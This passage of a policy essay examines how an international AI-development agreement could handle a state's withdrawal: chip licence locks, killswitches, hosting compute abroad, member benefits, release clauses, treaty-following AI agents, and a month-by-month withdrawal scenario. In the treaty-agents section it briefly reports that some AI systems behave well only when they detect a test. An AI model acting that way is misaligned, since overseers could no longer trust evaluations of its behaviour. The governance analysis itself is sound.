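Drafters could instead build the penalty for leaving into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a cryptographic key that unlocks a chip for a set amount of computation. Once that amount is used up, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or a treaty body issue the keys, which would let the issuer pause AI development even after the chips are in use.

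Scher and colleagues suggest a version for withdrawal that their draft does not include. Factories would fit all new AI chips with locks that need approval from several parties, and if one state left, the others would stop approving its licences. They also suggest mutual killswitches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. The nearest precedent is probably the Thor missiles that the United States stationed in Britain from 1958, which could be launched only if a British and an American officer both turned their keys. But the two countries were close allies, and the arrangement covered 60 missiles rather than a large part of either economy.

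Short licences would limit how much computing a state could do after expelling the monitors, but licences cannot replace monitoring of what the chips do. On the assumptions used earlier, a million chips perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. If the other parties stopped renewing a one-day licence just after issuing it, the departing state could still perform 35 times a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. With a 30-day licence, it could perform about 1,000 times the limit.

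*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility and lists hardware off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing among those that still need research and development. Most of the mechanisms it rates highly feasible only monitor chips or support administrative enforcement. Engineers might add licences to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls them, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers such licences "very unlikely to be secure against state actors". It adds that security cameras and similar safeguards might help, but these require physical access, which a departing state can end.

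Scher (2025) explains in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that security is so hard in this case because the adversary is a government that owns the chips. It could refuse to install the firmware, extract the secret key from the hardware, or make chips without locks. Chip designers have also neglected some basic precautions, such as hiring leading outside experts to attack their designs. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), correcting flawed security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

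Someone also has to build the hardware locks. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the US government could give Nvidia a defence contract to design verification hardware and legally compel it to prioritise the work. China would have little reason to trust locks made this way. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation.

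A killswitch would also make any crisis more dangerous, because each side would fear that the other, or a hacker, might switch off its hospitals, banks and military logistics. If the shutdown were permanent, a mistake could not be corrected. Withholding a licence is easier to reverse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a milder option where the other parties can see what a chip's licences cover but cannot veto them. That would calm fears of sabotage, but it would also remove the others' leverage over a state that left.

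Inspectors could limit the connections between chips instead. Large training runs need groups of chips to exchange results constantly, while running a finished model needs little traffic between groups. In Scher's account, slow links would leave a cluster useful for ordinary services but very inefficient for large training. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes a related proposal from the research organisation RAND to build the network limit into the chips themselves. Slow links would not let other governments shut down a departing state's clusters, and that state could rewire them once the inspectors had gone, so this method would delay a race but not prevent it.

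### Computing centres in third countries

Scher and colleagues also suggest moving key AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. Enforcement would then depend on the host country's police instead of chip locks, which are not yet reliable.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. But it kept some of its centrifuges, and after the deal broke down it enriched a new stock. A state that moved its chips abroad but kept its chip factories could rebuild its supply in the same way, though more slowly. Because models are only data, it could also copy them home and run them on hidden chips.

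Finding a host would be hard. Scher estimates that one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so hosting a million of them would take as much power as a million homes. The host would also have to resist bribes and threats from the owner, which might be a nuclear power. Governments also know that assets held abroad are vulnerable, since Western countries froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022. Hosting is more plausible for smaller members, which would often have to rent computing power abroad anyway.

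### Benefits for members only

MIRI's post proposes to encourage states to stay in the agreement by rewarding members and restricting trade with non-members. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share the cost of monitoring. Non-members would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and members would ban imports of their AI services. The import ban would also protect members' companies from outside firms that could undercut them by spending less on safety. A state that withdrew would automatically lose the benefits of membership and face the restrictions on non-members, as it would under the Montreal Protocol.

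The chip supply chain makes this a real threat even to the leading powers. American companies design most AI chips, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. If the United States left while Taiwan and the Netherlands stayed, American companies could lose their supply of new chips. China is trying to replicate each step of the chain, but MIRI judges that its progress is slow.

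Cutting off a state's chip supply would come too late to stop a race, because the state could keep using its existing chips for years, far longer than a banned training run would take. Sanctions agreed in advance have the same weakness, since even the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran took thirty days. Benefits and sanctions would have more influence on a government weighing its long-term interests than on one that expected to win a race quickly.

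Poorer members also have to believe that the benefits will continue. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that states behind in AI may doubt a leader's promise to share its gains, because they could not enforce the promise once the leader was further ahead. If the leader stopped sharing, those states would have less reason to stay.

### Releasing the parties that stay

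Under an ordinary withdrawal clause, the other parties remain bound after one state leaves. Suppose the United States left an AI agreement and began training. China could not wait a year while bound by the old limit, but to leave lawfully under the MIRI draft, it would have to give 12 months' notice and dismantle its own chips. China would almost certainly break the agreement instead.

A release clause would free the remaining parties if a major power left. The Washington Naval Treaty had the strongest form, in which one party's notice ended the treaty for all. The London naval treaty of 1930 had a milder form, often called an escalator clause, which let a party exceed its limits if a state not bound by them was building ships that threatened its security. The London treaty of 1936 had similar provisions. After Japan refused to say whether it was building larger battleships, the United States,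 Britain and France agreed in 1938 to raise their limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. They still had a limit, but the Second World War began the next year.

A release clause can deter withdrawal by freeing the other parties from the agreement when one leaves. In a hypothetical case, staying is worth 5 units to the leading power, racing alone is worth 10, and racing against rivals who are also free is worth 2. The leading power would leave if there were no release clause, since it could then race alone, but would stay if there were one, since leaving would be worth only 2.

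If the leading power wrongly believes that a rival is already cheating, and so sees no value in staying, it will leave despite the release clause, which then frees the other parties to race too. In its strongest form, the clause would also let a government end the limits for everyone by leaving. Drafters could instead release the others in steps, raising the limit only when monitors find that the departed state has passed it, and only as far as that state has gone. This would require good intelligence on a state that no longer admits inspectors, and the steps would have to come quickly, because a large training run might take only weeks.

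### AI agents that obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a different kind of commitment, in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) would follow their government's instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. Before acting, an agent would identify the treaty provisions that might apply, interpret them, estimate the risk of a breach, and refuse if the risk was too high. An official could then no longer order a quiet violation, and the other parties would need fewer intrusive inspections. The closest precedents are the written rules of conduct that AI companies already use to train their models.

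The article does not specify how such a treaty should handle withdrawal, except that a state's agents must know which version of the treaty applies to it. An agent that followed the usual withdrawal clause would accept the exit once the notice period ended, because the clause leaves the decision to the departing state. Until then, the agent would keep refusing banned tasks, which would make the notice period harder to ignore. It could also resist a doubtful suspension. If such agents had handled Russia's data exchanges under New START, which has no suspension clause, they might have kept sending the data after Russia announced its suspension in February 2023.

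Drafters could go further and have agents obey the treaty until an outside body confirmed the withdrawal. The article suggests a special tribunal to settle questions of interpretation, which could also rule on whether a withdrawal was valid. Governments that insist on judging their own supreme interests would probably resist giving it that power.

A government that has decided to leave can replace its agents with ones that do not follow the treaty. The agents are therefore much better at restraining secret cheating within a government than open withdrawal. Other states would also struggle to confirm that the agents they had approved were the ones in use. According to the article, current agents are too brittle and unreliable for the role, and some AI systems behave well only when they detect a test. Even a working agent might choose whichever defensible reading of the treaty favoured its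 own government.

### Would the leading powers sign?

The strictest terms might keep the United States and China from joining, or tempt them to cheat after they joined. Helfer and Finke both see this danger in rigid agreements. The burdens would also be unequal. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, and the dismantling duty would fall hardest on whichever state had the most chips.

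Supporters of strict terms can reply that governments accept more when they are more afraid. Finke notes that fear of nuclear war led states to accept nuclear inspections of a kind no international body had carried out before. Fear may have won agreement to inspections, but the NPT's members kept the right to leave on three months' notice.

A better approach is MIRI's staged plan, in which the United States and China would start by making promises about the use of AI and tracking their chips. They would then tell each other about major training runs and test verification methods together before accepting binding limits. They could phase in exit terms alongside these steps. Early licences might let each side see what chips were doing without giving anyone a veto, and a veto could follow once both sides had tested the locks. But neither side would have much leverage over the other in the early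 years.

### A leading power gives notice

Suppose state A, a leading power with a million chips, decides that the danger is exaggerated and gives 12 months' notice of withdrawal. The agreement has all of these terms except shut-off switches and hosting abroad. Another party, B, is a rival with 500,000 chips and must approve A's chip licences. A begins dismantling after two months and then disables 100,000 chips a month. The last column shows how long A's remaining chips would take to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the limit.

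| Month | What A does | What the other parties do | A's chips left | Time for the banned run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives notice | Recount A's chips, shorten its licences to one day and open talks | 1,000,000 | 14 days |
| 2 | Agrees a dismantling schedule | Stop sending A new chips and chipmaking parts | 1,000,000 | 14 days |
| 4 | Has disabled a fifth of its chips | Agree on sanctions and on what would trigger release | 800,000 | 18 days |
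| 7 | Has disabled half | Offer A new terms if it stays | 500,000 | 29 days |
| 10 | Has disabled four-fifths | Inspect A's chip factories | 200,000 | 72 days |
| 12 | Leaves | End A's access to shared clusters and members' markets | No large clusters | Not practical |

Disabling the first half of the chips only doubles the time A would need, and most of the protection comes in the last two months. The other parties should therefore ask A to switch off most of its clusters at the start, under seal, and destroy them at the end. This would also make it easier for A to change its mind, since under the schedule above it would already have lost half its chips if it revoked its notice in month 7.

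Suppose A expels the inspectors in month 7 and claims to suspend the agreement. If the chip locks hold, A's one-day licences let it perform at most 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 17 times the limit, before its chips stop. If A's engineers have found a way around the locks, which seems likely with current technology, it can finish the banned run in 29 days.

B learns of the expulsion at once but has few good responses. Sanctions would take months to hurt A, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres would risk war. B could invoke the release clause and start its own run. If it began a week after A, it would finish a week after A, and by month 9 neither would be observing any limit. The smaller members would still be bound unless the clause released them too, and few would have enough chips to exceed the limits.
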